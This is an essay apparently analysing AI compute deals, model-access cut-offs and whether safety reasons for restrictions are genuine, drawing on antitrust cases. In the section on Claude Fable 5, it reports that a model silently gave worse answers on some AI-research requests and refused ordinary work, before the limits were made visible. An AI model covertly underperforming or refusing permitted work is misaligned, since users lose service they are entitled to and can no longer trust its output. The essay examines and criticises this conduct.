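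If the right exists, its main practical value would be to let SpaceX act faster. SpaceX can already leave without giving a reason once the locked-in period ends, so it needs a separate safety right only to act during that period or without waiting 90 days. A real emergency might require that. If an AI system were attacking hospitals, for example, SpaceX should not have to wait 90 days to act.

But SpaceX might not stop the dangerous system by taking back its chips. Anthropic could run the system on chips from Amazon or Google and cut back on less important work to make room. Heim and colleagues explained that cloud providers find it much easier to close a whole account than to stop one model. So SpaceX would interrupt many harmless uses, and the dangerous system might keep running unless Anthropic's other suppliers acted too.

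Reclaiming the chips would also seriously damage Anthropic's business. Musk did not define harm or say who would investigate it, and he has also given a commercial reason for wanting the chips back. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out of the lease but added that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". If SpaceX reclaimed the chips during a shortage, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it did so because of harm or because it needed the compute.

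The right Musk claims could be both a safety term and a rival's threat. He may sincerely want to stop a dangerous AI system, but Anthropic would still have reason to avoid annoying him. As he has described it, the right would do little for safety while posing a strong commercial threat. A term that named specific harms and let someone outside SpaceX confirm them would improve safety more and be harder to use against a competitor.

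### Withholding compute from rivals

Economists call withholding something that rivals need, or charging them more for it, to weaken them "input foreclosure". Suppose a cloud provider owns 15% of one developer and could earn 10 by renting compute to a second. If it refuses and the second developer finds no other compute, the first gains 40 in profit from its rival's customers. The cloud provider's share of that is 6, so it would earn more by renting to the second developer.

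Now suppose the first developer has promised to buy its compute from the same cloud provider. Its new customers bring the provider another 5 in cloud profits. The provider now gains 11 by refusing the rival, more than the 10 it gives up. An investor that is also the supplier can therefore profit from foreclosure even when its stake alone would be too small to justify it.

The result depends on whether the rival can get compute elsewhere. If it has an even chance of doing so, refusal is worth only 5.5 on average, and the provider should serve it. But during a shortage, the provider can rent the same chips to someone else for nearly as much, so refusal costs almost nothing and is profitable even at 5.5. Suppliers therefore have the strongest incentive to foreclose rivals when chips are scarce, which is also when they can most easily blame the shortage for their refusal.

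The FTC study contains evidence of scarcity but does not show deliberate foreclosure. One cloud provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed compute for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. Another internal document records a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the chips. A start-up with no compute suffers the same loss whether the cause is scarcity or foreclosure, but a rule against favouring partners would not help much if the chips had gone to whoever signed the largest contract.

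### Tying capital, chips and cloud services together

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. An investor does something similar when it offers capital on condition that the developer buys its cloud services. FTC staff could not tell whether developers could have obtained capital and compute without accepting the other terms. They found that at least one investor wanted to ensure a leading developer was not training its models only on a competitor's chips.

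American courts generally ask whether the seller has market power over the product that the customer really wants. In 2023 a developer that needed billions of dollars might have had few other investors to turn to. That argument is much weaker for Anthropic now that it has so much cash. A tie between chips and cloud services would be more serious, since money does not remove a shortage of chips. When the FTC published its study, Amazon and Google each offered its own AI chips only through its own cloud, so a developer that depended on either company's chips also had to use that company's other services.

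This link has weakened for the largest customers. Anthropic now leases some chips directly and has them installed in data centres that other companies run for it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists a reported chip lease of about $36 billion among Anthropic's commitments. A smaller developer could not easily copy that arrangement.

### Does using several suppliers solve the problem?

Defenders of these deals can point out that Anthropic no longer depends on one supplier. The investment company InterCapital counted three types of chip across Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and called this "genuine supply optionality". Under the Google deal, the chip company Broadcom is to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027 to 2031. Anthropic has also agreed to spend $31 billion with Microsoft and up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud providers, Nscale and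 Lambda.

Using several suppliers makes a threat from any one of them less dangerous, but does not remove it. Suppose a developer gets 25 units of compute from each of four suppliers, and one stops. If the other three can each provide 10% more, they replace only 7.5 of the missing 25 units. The developer loses 17.5% of its compute, which is painful but less than the total loss it would suffer with a single supplier.

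Supporters can also say that Amazon and Google have strong reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer, because both own shares in it and each expects it to spend more than $100 billion on cloud services. This helps Anthropic more than a start-up competitor, which has no such shareholders and may be unable to sign with even one large provider. Long contracts with big developers can help pay for new data centres, but they leave less compute for everyone else until those centres open.

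### Which rights create control?

A right merely compensates an investor for risk if it pays out when the developer does well and doesn't influence the developer's decisions. A right gives its holder control if the holder can use it to change those decisions or to remove the alternatives that would let the developer refuse the holder's demands.

| Right | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|
| Shares without votes, or a share of profits | Mainly rewards risk |
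| Spending commitment | Mainly rewards risk if it covers a small part of the developer's needs; works like exclusivity if it covers most of them |
| Exclusive supply of compute | Creates control by removing alternatives |
| Duty to offer models on the investor's cloud at the same time and quality | Gives the investor some control over how the developer sells |
| Advance notice of decisions, or access to accounts and technical plans | Ordinary oversight for a purely financial investor; a source of control for one that competes with the developer |
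| Exit on short notice | Creates control if finding new compute takes longer than the notice period |
| Right to take back compute immediately, at the supplier's own judgement | Creates strong control, especially when the supplier is a rival |

A safety regime has little reason to limit the profits of an investor like Amazon, but good reason to examine exclusivity, competitors' access to information and short notice periods. Voting rights are a poor guide to bargaining power. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic but also provide it with compute and sales, and SpaceX could disrupt Anthropic within months through its supply contract alone.

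Rights that only compensate investors and suppliers for risk could also give them control if a developer ran short of money. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, had reached about $900.9 billion by its November filing. Its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. It has warned that slower growth could make it more likely to default on its financing. If a developer struggled to pay, a supplier could offer it more time in return for exclusivity, a board seat or cheap access to the next model.

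## When ending access to a model is abusive

SpaceX can end Anthropic's compute lease on 90 days' notice. In August 2026 it received a similar notice from OpenAI, which said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, the coding tool SpaceX had just bought. Developers had cut off customers before, and most supply contracts end eventually, so ending one is not abusive in itself. The four cases below differ in what prompted them, how much warning the customer had and what the supplier stood to gain.

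| Cut-off | Trigger | Notice | Stated reason | Rivalry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | Scarce compute should go to lasting customers | Windsurf's expected owner competed with Anthropic | The purchase collapsed, and access returned under a different owner |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI's use of Claude | Not made public | Breach of a ban on building competing products | Direct | OpenAI lost general access |
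| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | SpaceX's purchase of Cursor | 76 days | Distrust of Elon Musk's companies | Both sides sell models and coding tools | OpenAI extended access, then agreed new terms |
| Meta and rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, January 2026 | A change in Meta's own terms | About three months | Chatbots strained a service built for other uses | Meta has its own assistant on WhatsApp | Competition authorities intervened |

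### Two cut-offs by Anthropic

Windsurf made a coding tool that let programmers choose among several companies' models. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, although Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for it.

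Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for customers it would still be working with later, and he thought it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A shortage could justify rationing every customer, but only the second reason explains why Anthropic singled out Windsurf.

Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's supply of Claude, an important model, because of reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Windsurf could buy some capacity through other companies, but five days' notice gave it little time to arrange enough. OpenAI's deal collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left of Windsurf and regained access to Claude.

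In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and that Anthropic's terms prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing services. OpenAI answered that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

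Although OpenAI and Anthropic were direct competitors, this cut-off is easier to defend than the one at Windsurf. OpenAI had strong models and did not need Claude to keep its products running. Anthropic also still allowed the uses that mattered most to outsiders, such as safety testing, since a competitor's tests can find problems that a developer has missed. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had gone beyond ordinary testing, but a mistake about that would have inconvenienced OpenAI without threatening its business.

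### How a change-of-control clause works

OpenAI's contract with Cursor contained a change-of-control clause, which lets one side end a deal when the other is bought. Suppliers ask for these clauses because they choose customers partly by who owns them. A developer may be willing to give an independent coding tool early access to its best model, but not want a competitor to gain that access by buying the tool. The clause lets the developer end the deal without having to prove that the new owner has done anything wrong.

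The clause also creates an opportunity for hold-up, but a deadline for using it limits that opportunity. OpenAI had only a short period after the purchase to cancel, so it could not threaten Cursor indefinitely. The deadline may also lead a supplier to give notice during talks simply to keep its right to leave from expiring.

A company's buyer can read its supply contracts and adjust the offer accordingly. Suppose a coding tool is worth 100 with a particular model and 90 without it, and the buyer thinks there is an even chance that the supplier will end access. The buyer would offer up to 95, so the tool's original owners would bear the expected loss. The programmers who use the tool usually haven't seen the contract, and they get no discount for the risk.

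A supplier that wants to buy the tool has an advantage over other bidders because it knows it will not cut off its own tool. In the example, it could win with an offer of 96, although the tool is worth 100 to it. Dotan (2025) reported in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* that OpenAI was an early investor in Anysphere, Cursor's maker, and had once tried to buy the company. There is no sign that OpenAI used the clause to deter other buyers, but an authority reviewing such a sale would have reason to ask whether the supplier had done so.

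### From notice to new agreement

SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models on 12 November. This was the longest notice the contract allowed, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Cursor could keep the models it already had until then but would not get any new ones, including Astra.

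OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, citing two examples from companies that are now part of SpaceX. Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken its contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that he admitted using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train xAI's own, a process called distillation.

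SpaceX's ownership of both Cursor and the Grok models made the same thing possible again. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that Cursor produces a large, concentrated stream of answers about writing, reviewing and repairing code, which could be valuable training data for Grok. It also notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

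Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the companies were already talking. Within hours Anthropic promised more compute to support Claude in Cursor.

Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor. An OpenAI help page listed three ways to do so: paying OpenAI directly through their own account, going through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, or installing Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The first two would have worked for ordinary chat and for agents running on the programmer's machine, but not for autocomplete, automatic choice of model, agents running in the cloud or Cursor's command-line tool. A company that relied on those features would have had to change models or tools.

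On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it and, according to Clubic, set no new end date. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool and added Astra. OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also credited technical progress by both teams, without describing it.

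Cursor's existing service from OpenAI therefore never stopped. But for the last 20 days before the agreement, its customers had no published date to plan around, which is worse in one way than a fixed deadline. Under Pettit's definition, OpenAI dominated these customers even though it treated them well, because they depended on its discretion.

### How much Cursor depended on OpenAI

Many reports of the dispute repeated that OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's use. The figure comes from Truell, who posted on the night of the announcement that "OpenAI models serve about 5% of Cursor user traffic" (reproduced in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). Engadget reported this as 5% of the tool's customers, which is a different claim. If all customers used Cursor equally, and half of them sent one request in ten to an OpenAI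 model while the rest sent none, OpenAI would serve 5% of the traffic, but half the customers would notice when it left.

Truell did not say how he measured traffic or over what period, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the 5% figure. He also had reasons to make the loss look small, since he was trying to keep customers and was about to negotiate with OpenAI. In the same post, he said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business, which suggests it depended on OpenAI more than that figure implies.

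Even an accurate figure would cover only the models that Cursor already had. Suppose a coding tool gets 5% of its revenue from models it is about to lose, and half of that use would move to other models in the same tool. It would lose 2.5% of its revenue. If 10% of its customers left for a competing tool with a much better model that it could not get, the loss would be four times as large. OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra may have put more pressure on SpaceX than the November deadline did.

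SpaceX was also much less dependent on OpenAI than most deployers would be. It trained its own frontier models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor had offered one of them, Grok 4.5, on every plan since July. Cursor also kept access to Claude. A small company with one supplier and no model of its own would have been in a much weaker position under the same clause.

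### Two readings of the threat

OpenAI's defenders can say that the threat was a proper use of a supplier's bargaining power. OpenAI had a specific worry, based on an admission under oath, and could not easily detect distillation through another company's product. It used a right that Cursor had accepted, gave the longest notice available and kept supplying existing customers. SpaceX then accepted protections that OpenAI presumably could not get under the old contract. On this reading, the dispute had the outcome a safety regime is meant to produce, with better safeguards and no loss of service.

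But the protections may serve purposes other than public safety. A ban on training Grok with OpenAI's outputs mainly protects OpenAI's investment, although it also has some safety value if copying would spread dangerous abilities to a model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI mentioned its "new level of accountability" for Astra, but most of its notice concerned broken contracts. OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux told reporters that "it boils down to trust", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

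The planned cut-off would also have left copying possible, because programmers using their own OpenAI accounts would still have been reading answers from OpenAI's models inside a SpaceX product. IDC expected those accounts to make misuse easier to trace, because each customer would have a direct contract with OpenAI.

The less charitable reading is that OpenAI used customers' dependence on its models against Cursor, the company that served them. OpenAI sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, and its help page offered Codex as one of the replacements. IDC thought the withdrawal would make Codex more important to programmers who wanted OpenAI's strongest models in a tool designed for those models, and that this advantage helped explain why OpenAI would give up revenue from Cursor. A long feud between Musk and OpenAI's leaders gave both sides another motive, unrelated to safety or code.

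That reading also has a problem. If Truell's figure was roughly right, OpenAI was threatening little of Cursor's existing business and had something to lose as well. Clubic relayed guesses by the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Nobody has confirmed either. If both are correct, each company had something to offer the other, and OpenAI may have backed down because the threat was harming it more than it expected.

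Anthropic's behaviour fits a commercial explanation better than a fixed rule about rivals. It restricted Windsurf's access when OpenAI was about to buy the company, but promised Cursor more capacity after SpaceX had bought it, although both buyers trained competing models. IDC suggests that Anthropic did not want to risk its supply of compute from SpaceX. This is an inference, and Anthropic may also have had more compute to sell in 2026 or less reason to fear Grok. But if IDC is right, a deployer's access to a model can depend on what else the deployer's owner can offer the model's developer.

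### What the undisclosed terms would show

The companies have not published the protections they agreed to, and Reuters (2026) reported that neither disclosed the financial terms. Those terms would help decide between the two readings.

| Term | Would support the view that the threat secured safer use | Would support the view that OpenAI exploited dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Use of outputs | SpaceX must keep them away from Grok's training data, and someone checks | Cursor also may not develop features that compete with Codex |
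| Price | Similar to what comparable customers pay | Higher than before, with no matching rise in OpenAI's costs |
| Placement | Users choose freely among models | Cursor must favour OpenAI's models or promote Codex |
| Compute | No link, or a separate deal at a market price | SpaceX supplies OpenAI cheaply in return for model access |
| Ending the contract | Named breaches, time to correct them and an outside decision | OpenAI may leave at short notice for almost any reason |

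The old contract would matter as much as the new one, because if it already banned distillation and allowed audits, the threat added little protection. The record of the negotiations would also help. If SpaceX had offered the same protections before 28 August and OpenAI had refused them, OpenAI could not claim it needed the threat to get them.

OpenAI could have obtained both strict limits on training and a higher price in the same negotiation. A regulator could accept the limits and object to the price, but it would need to see the contract, because a press statement about "stronger protections" would be true whether or not the price also rose.

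### The European right to leave a supplier

The EU's Data Act already has rules meant to stop cloud customers from becoming trapped. According to The Next Web, since September 2025 customers have been able to switch providers on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch.

These switching rules apply when the customer decides to leave. If the supplier ends the relationship, they give the customer no right to continued service and set no minimum notice. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice because their contract required it. The rules would also have allowed a contract with five days' notice, although competition law or a national law on economic dependence might still have applied.

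Legislators could fill this gap by requiring a supplier to wait, before ending access, for as long as the Act allows for an ordinary switch. That is about 90 days, made up of two months' notice and 30 days for the move. The rule would have given Cursor only two weeks more than it got, but would have made a great difference to Windsurf. It would need an exception for dangerous customers, and 90 days would still be too short for a deployer that had spent six months adapting its product to one model.

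It is unclear whether the switching rules cover model access. They apply to what the Act calls data processing services, which give customers network access to shared computing resources that scale with demand. A deployer that sends requests to a model uses shared computers in this way and pays by usage. But it is buying answers from a particular model and cannot run its own software on those machines. The Next Web considered the definition broad but reported that nobody had ruled on the point by the end of August 2026.

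A ruling in deployers' favour would help some of them more than others. A company that had stored documents and conversation records with a developer could take them to a competitor, but one that had fine-tuned a closed model would probably have to leave the tuned model behind, because it contains the developer's trade secrets. Programmers who used Cursor had no contract with OpenAI for the models Cursor supplied, so a right for deployers would have benefited them only through SpaceX.

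### WhatsApp and the power to restore access

Competition authorities have moved faster over WhatsApp, where Meta cut off access to users rather than to a model. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's service for businesses so that general-purpose AI assistants, which compete with its own Meta AI, would have to leave by 15 January 2026. Shops could still use AI to answer questions about orders. Meta said the general-purpose assistants placed a heavy load on a system it had built for businesses to communicate with their customers.

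In February 2026, after Italy's competition authority had ordered Meta to suspend the terms, the European Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures, subject to Meta's reply. Its preliminary view was that Meta was probably dominant in messaging apps and appeared to be abusing that position by shutting out rival assistants. The measures were meant to stop the policy from doing lasting harm to the market.

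The Commission can issue an interim order before completing its investigation, but only if it has evidence that an infringement is likely and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The procedure is meant for markets where a final decision might come after the excluded companies have left the market. People could get used to the one assistant inside an app they open every day, and fining Meta years later would not bring back a competitor that had closed.

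Notice protects customers only if they can use the time to find a reasonable replacement. The assistants had about three months to prepare, longer than OpenAI gave Cursor. But the notice was less useful to them because, although they could reach people through their own apps, they had no comparable messaging service to move to.

Cursor would have been very unlikely to obtain a similar order. It had access to other frontier models, OpenAI faces several strong competitors, and the order would have required evidence of harm to competition, not just to one company. Restoring access also carried different risks. Putting a chatbot back on WhatsApp for a few months might strain Meta's servers, whereas forcing a developer to supply its most capable cyber model to a company it distrusts could cause irreversible harm.

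### Separating an ordinary ending from an abusive one

Cutting off a rival is not abusive in itself, since OpenAI could lose access to Claude without losing its business. The cases suggest first asking whether the customer could replace the lost access before the notice period ended. Windsurf could not fully replace it in five days, and the WhatsApp assistants might not have been able to even in a year. If a good replacement is available in time, ending access is usually an ordinary business decision.

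If the customer is trapped, it matters what the supplier gains by ending access. Suppose a developer earns 10 a year by supplying a coding tool, and sees a 5% chance that the tool's new owner will copy its model and cause a loss of 300. The expected loss is 15, more than the 10 it earns, so the developer should end supply even if it sells no coding tool itself. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is 3, and ending supply would sacrifice 7. The developer might still do it out of excessive caution, or because it expects to gain more than 7 from customers who switch to its own tool. The second motive resembles the Aspen case, where Ski Co. turned away profitable sales to weaken Highlands.

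Outsiders will rarely know those probabilities, but they can see whether the supplier's action fits its stated reason. Anthropic said OpenAI had used Claude to help build competing products, and Anthropic stopped that use while still allowing safety tests. OpenAI was most concerned about SpaceX's future access to Astra, so it withheld Astra immediately and kept the older models available. A supplier that raised the same concern about training data and then cut off model access for every product its customer sold would need a better explanation.

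Whether ending access is abusive also depends on the terms for restoring it. If the customer can regain access by accepting an audit or separating its training data, it can address the supplier's concern. If it can regain access only by paying more, dropping a competing product or giving up its own compute, the supplier's demands do not follow from its original concern. An ending that begins properly can also become abusive during the talks, so the Cursor case cannot be decided on the 28 August notice alone.

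By these standards, the WhatsApp exclusion looks most like abuse, because Meta controlled a route to users that its rivals could not replace and reserved it for its own assistant. OpenAI's notice to Cursor was closer to an ordinary end to supply, though the terms that followed could change that judgement. Anthropic had a reasonable objection to supplying Windsurf when OpenAI was about to own it, but little excuse for cutting it off in five days. Anthropic could have kept supplying the existing models for three months and withheld new ones, as OpenAI later did with Cursor.

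## Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A supplier can also restrict what customers do with a model without ending their access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly made the model worse at helping to build other advanced language models. Anthropic gave a safety reason, but the restriction also protected its business.

### One restriction, two motives

Suppose a developer is considering whether to stop its model from helping with one kind of research. It could block only the most worrying requests, or a much broader range that includes a lot of ordinary work.

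| | Narrow limit | Broad limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the developer loses | 5 | 9 |
| Harm to other people that it prevents | 8 | 9 |
| Profit it gains from weakened rivals | 6 | 12 |
| Net value if it ignores the profit from rivals | 3 | 0 |
| Net value if it ignores harm to other people | 1 | 3 |
| Net value if it counts everything | 9 | 12 |

If the narrow limit were the only option, a developer that cared about safety and one that cared only about profit would both adopt it, so outsiders could not infer the motive from the limit. If the broad limit were also available, the developer that cared about safety would still choose the narrow one, but the developer that cared only about profit would choose the broad one. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the motive from the details of a restriction than from the fact that it exists.

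A developer that counted everything, including profit, would also choose the broad limit. It would sincerely value safety, but the extra profit would explain why it blocked so much ordinary work. So proof that a developer cares about safety does not show that safety explains every part of its policy.

### What Anthropic hid and then changed

Fable 5 openly passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. For restricted AI research requests, it would instead give worse answers without notifying the user. These restrictions covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that spread training over many machines or run its first and largest stage.

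Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's original wording, which listed three possible methods of silent intervention. Anthropic could change the user's request before it reached the model, steer the model's internal calculations, or add a small set of retrained parameters. Willison believed that Anthropic had never announced such interventions before.

Anthropic disclosed the limits in the model's system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety tests. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable as much as the average customer, the limits would affect at least 30% of their requests, or at least 3% if they used it ten times as much.

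Researchers protested within hours. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, describes the new arrangement. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable passes a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Software that connects to Fable directly normally gets a refusal with a reason, although its developer can arrange for another model to answer. Anthropic still limits the same kind of research, but customers can now see when it does.

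### Anthropic's reason and its critics

Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards, but admitted it did not know how serious this risk was. It argued that a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break its existing ban on using Claude to build competing models.

That argument has some support. Anthropic did not officially offer Claude in China, but developers there routinely found ways to use it. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought they might find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own model development with Fable 5. The limit could therefore slow developers that a contract could not, but it would slow a careful competitor as much as a careless one.

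Anthropic had also described the danger in a risk report in February, four months before it released Fable 5, so it did not invent the concern to answer its critics. But the contents list of the revised system card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". A lawyer trying to show a commercial motive would quote that phrase, though it may simply describe the use that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

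The secrecy drew criticism even from people who accepted Anthropic's other restrictions. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to limit help with cybersecurity and biology and had done so consistently. He asked why it had not handled AI research as openly, and suspected that it wanted to entrench its lead. After the change, he praised Anthropic for acting quickly but said it had not fully repaired the trust it had broken.

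Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the secrecy greatly strengthened the argument that developers exaggerate dangers to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable would become "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's stated limits did not cover medical research itself, so his objection applies mainly to projects that train their own large models or that Anthropic's filters flag by mistake.

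Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was restricting. He argued that a developer worried about the pace of progress should instead give everyone else access to the model and keep its own researchers away from it. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, though a developer in second place might use the best model to move ahead. But he was right that Anthropic's policy restrained only other people.

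Later evidence made his objection more important. METR, an independent organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Employees using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though that figure comes from METR's interviews and informal polls.

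METR's findings support Anthropic's claim that a strong model can speed up AI development. They also show how much a rival might lose without one, so they strengthen both the safety reason and the commercial motive.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, accepted that Anthropic might have both safety and commercial motives. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models, even if some were purely competitive. He considered hiding the limits a serious mistake. His view resembles the case for earned advantages, which holds that a developer doesn't need a safety reason to refuse to help its competitors. But a developer that gives a safety reason is asking customers and regulators to tolerate the restriction for the public's sake, so they can fairly ask whether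 the reason is true.

### When a dominant firm says a rival is dangerous

The leading European case concerns Hilti, which made nail guns that used explosive cartridges to drive nails into concrete and steel. Two smaller companies, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails for Hilti's guns, but their customers also needed Hilti's cartridge strips. Hilti sold some customers the strips only if they also bought its nails, and it reduced discounts for customers who ordered strips alone. The European Commission fined Hilti 6 million ecus, the unit that preceded the euro.

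Hilti replied that its rivals' nails were unsafe. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), the EU's Court of First Instance rejected this defence without deciding whether the nails were dangerous. British law already punished the sale of dangerous products, and British authorities could enforce it, but Hilti had never asked them to rule on the nails. Hilti argued that going to the authorities would have hurt the two rival companies more than its own measures did, but the court rejected that too. The judges held that a dominant firm may not act on its own initiative to remove products that it "rightly or wrongly" considers dangerous.

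Hilti's case helps separate two kinds of AI restriction. Anthropic has Fable refuse to write malicious software to prevent harm that the model would directly help cause. Fable also refuses to help design training systems, but there Anthropic is worried about a model that someone else may build later, which is closer to Hilti's complaint about its rivals' nails.

But the comparison has limits. Hilti used its control over cartridges to keep customers from buying its rivals' nails, whereas Anthropic restricted only its own model. Hilti could also have gone to an established product-safety authority, while Anthropic had no obvious official to ask whether a particular developer's research was safe enough to assist. Finally, the rule applies only to dominant firms, and Anthropic may not be one.

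### How a stated reason becomes a pretext

In the leading American case, Eastman Kodak sold and repaired photocopiers and other office equipment, and independent companies offered repairs for less. In the mid-1980s Kodak stopped selling parts to those companies. It said it wanted to maintain the quality of repairs, control the cost of keeping parts in stock and stop independent companies from profiting from its investment.

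In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the US Supreme Court let the repair companies take their claim to trial. The justices found enough evidence for a jury to doubt Kodak's reasons, though they did not decide that those reasons were false. Kodak said it was concerned about the quality of repairs, but some customers preferred the independent companies' work, and Kodak let owners repair their own machines. Kodak also argued that its customers were sophisticated enough to work out the lifetime cost of a copier, yet would blame the copier for a bad repair.

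A jury later found against Kodak, and in 1997 a federal appeals court upheld most of the verdict. By then Kodak was also citing its patents to defend the policy. The judges thought the jury could treat this as a pretext, partly because a Kodak manager had testified that he was not thinking about patents when the company adopted the policy.

In the Kodak ruling, the Supreme Court accepted that Kodak might have power over customers who already owned its copiers and would find it expensive to switch, even though it faced strong competition for new customers. A deployer that has built its product around one model is in a similar position to those existing customers. Lower courts have often read the ruling narrowly, and a deployer would have a better chance of succeeding under it if the developer changed its policy after the deployer had committed to the model.

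American courts are less willing to accept a safety argument for preventing competition altogether. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that bidding would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The case concerned an agreement among competitors, so it would matter most if several AI developers jointly decided which research to block.

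### Who has to prove the reason

Under EU law, a dominant firm can defend conduct that would otherwise be abusive by showing that it had a good reason for it, which lawyers call objective justification. The competition authority first has to prove that the firm is dominant and that its conduct can shut out competitors. The firm then has to support its justification with arguments and evidence, so merely asserting a safety reason is not enough. If the firm does support it, the authority has to explain why the justification fails, as the EU's General Court held in *Microsoft v Commission* (2007). The authority therefore carries the final burden of proving an abuse.

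The restriction must also be necessary and proportionate. In 2009 guidance, the European Commission accepted that a dominant firm might need to exclude a customer or competitor for health or safety reasons connected with the nature of the product. It added, following the Hilti case, that public authorities normally set and enforce safety standards.

In American monopolisation cases, a plaintiff must first show that a firm's conduct harms competition. The firm then offers a legitimate business reason, and the plaintiff tries to show that the reason is a pretext or that the harm outweighs the benefit. Rebutting a safety reason can be difficult in an AI case because the developer holds most of the evidence about how dangerous its model is. The plaintiff may also need records of how the developer chose its restriction, including any milder options it rejected.

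### Six signs of a real safety reason

These cases and the dispute over Fable suggest six signs of a safety reason that outsiders can look for. The supplier should name a specific risk, make the restriction visible, keep it narrow, treat comparable customers equally, limit its own use and choose the mildest measure that works.

| Sign | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the change | Who could check |
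|---|---|---|---|
| Specific risk | Partly met | Partly met | Anyone can read the stated reason, but only testers with access to the model can measure the danger |
| Visible restriction | Not met for users, despite the notice in the system card | Met | Users can see a notice, but only someone with inside access can rule out other hidden limits |
| Narrow scope | Met on paper | Met on paper, with more mistakes expected | An auditor with Anthropic's records |
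| Equal treatment | Outside customers apparently faced the same limits | Same | Customers or an auditor sending identical requests from different accounts |
| Limits on the supplier's own use | Not met | Not met | An investigator inside the company, such as METR |
| No milder measure | Not met | Uncertain | Independent experts who can test the alternatives |

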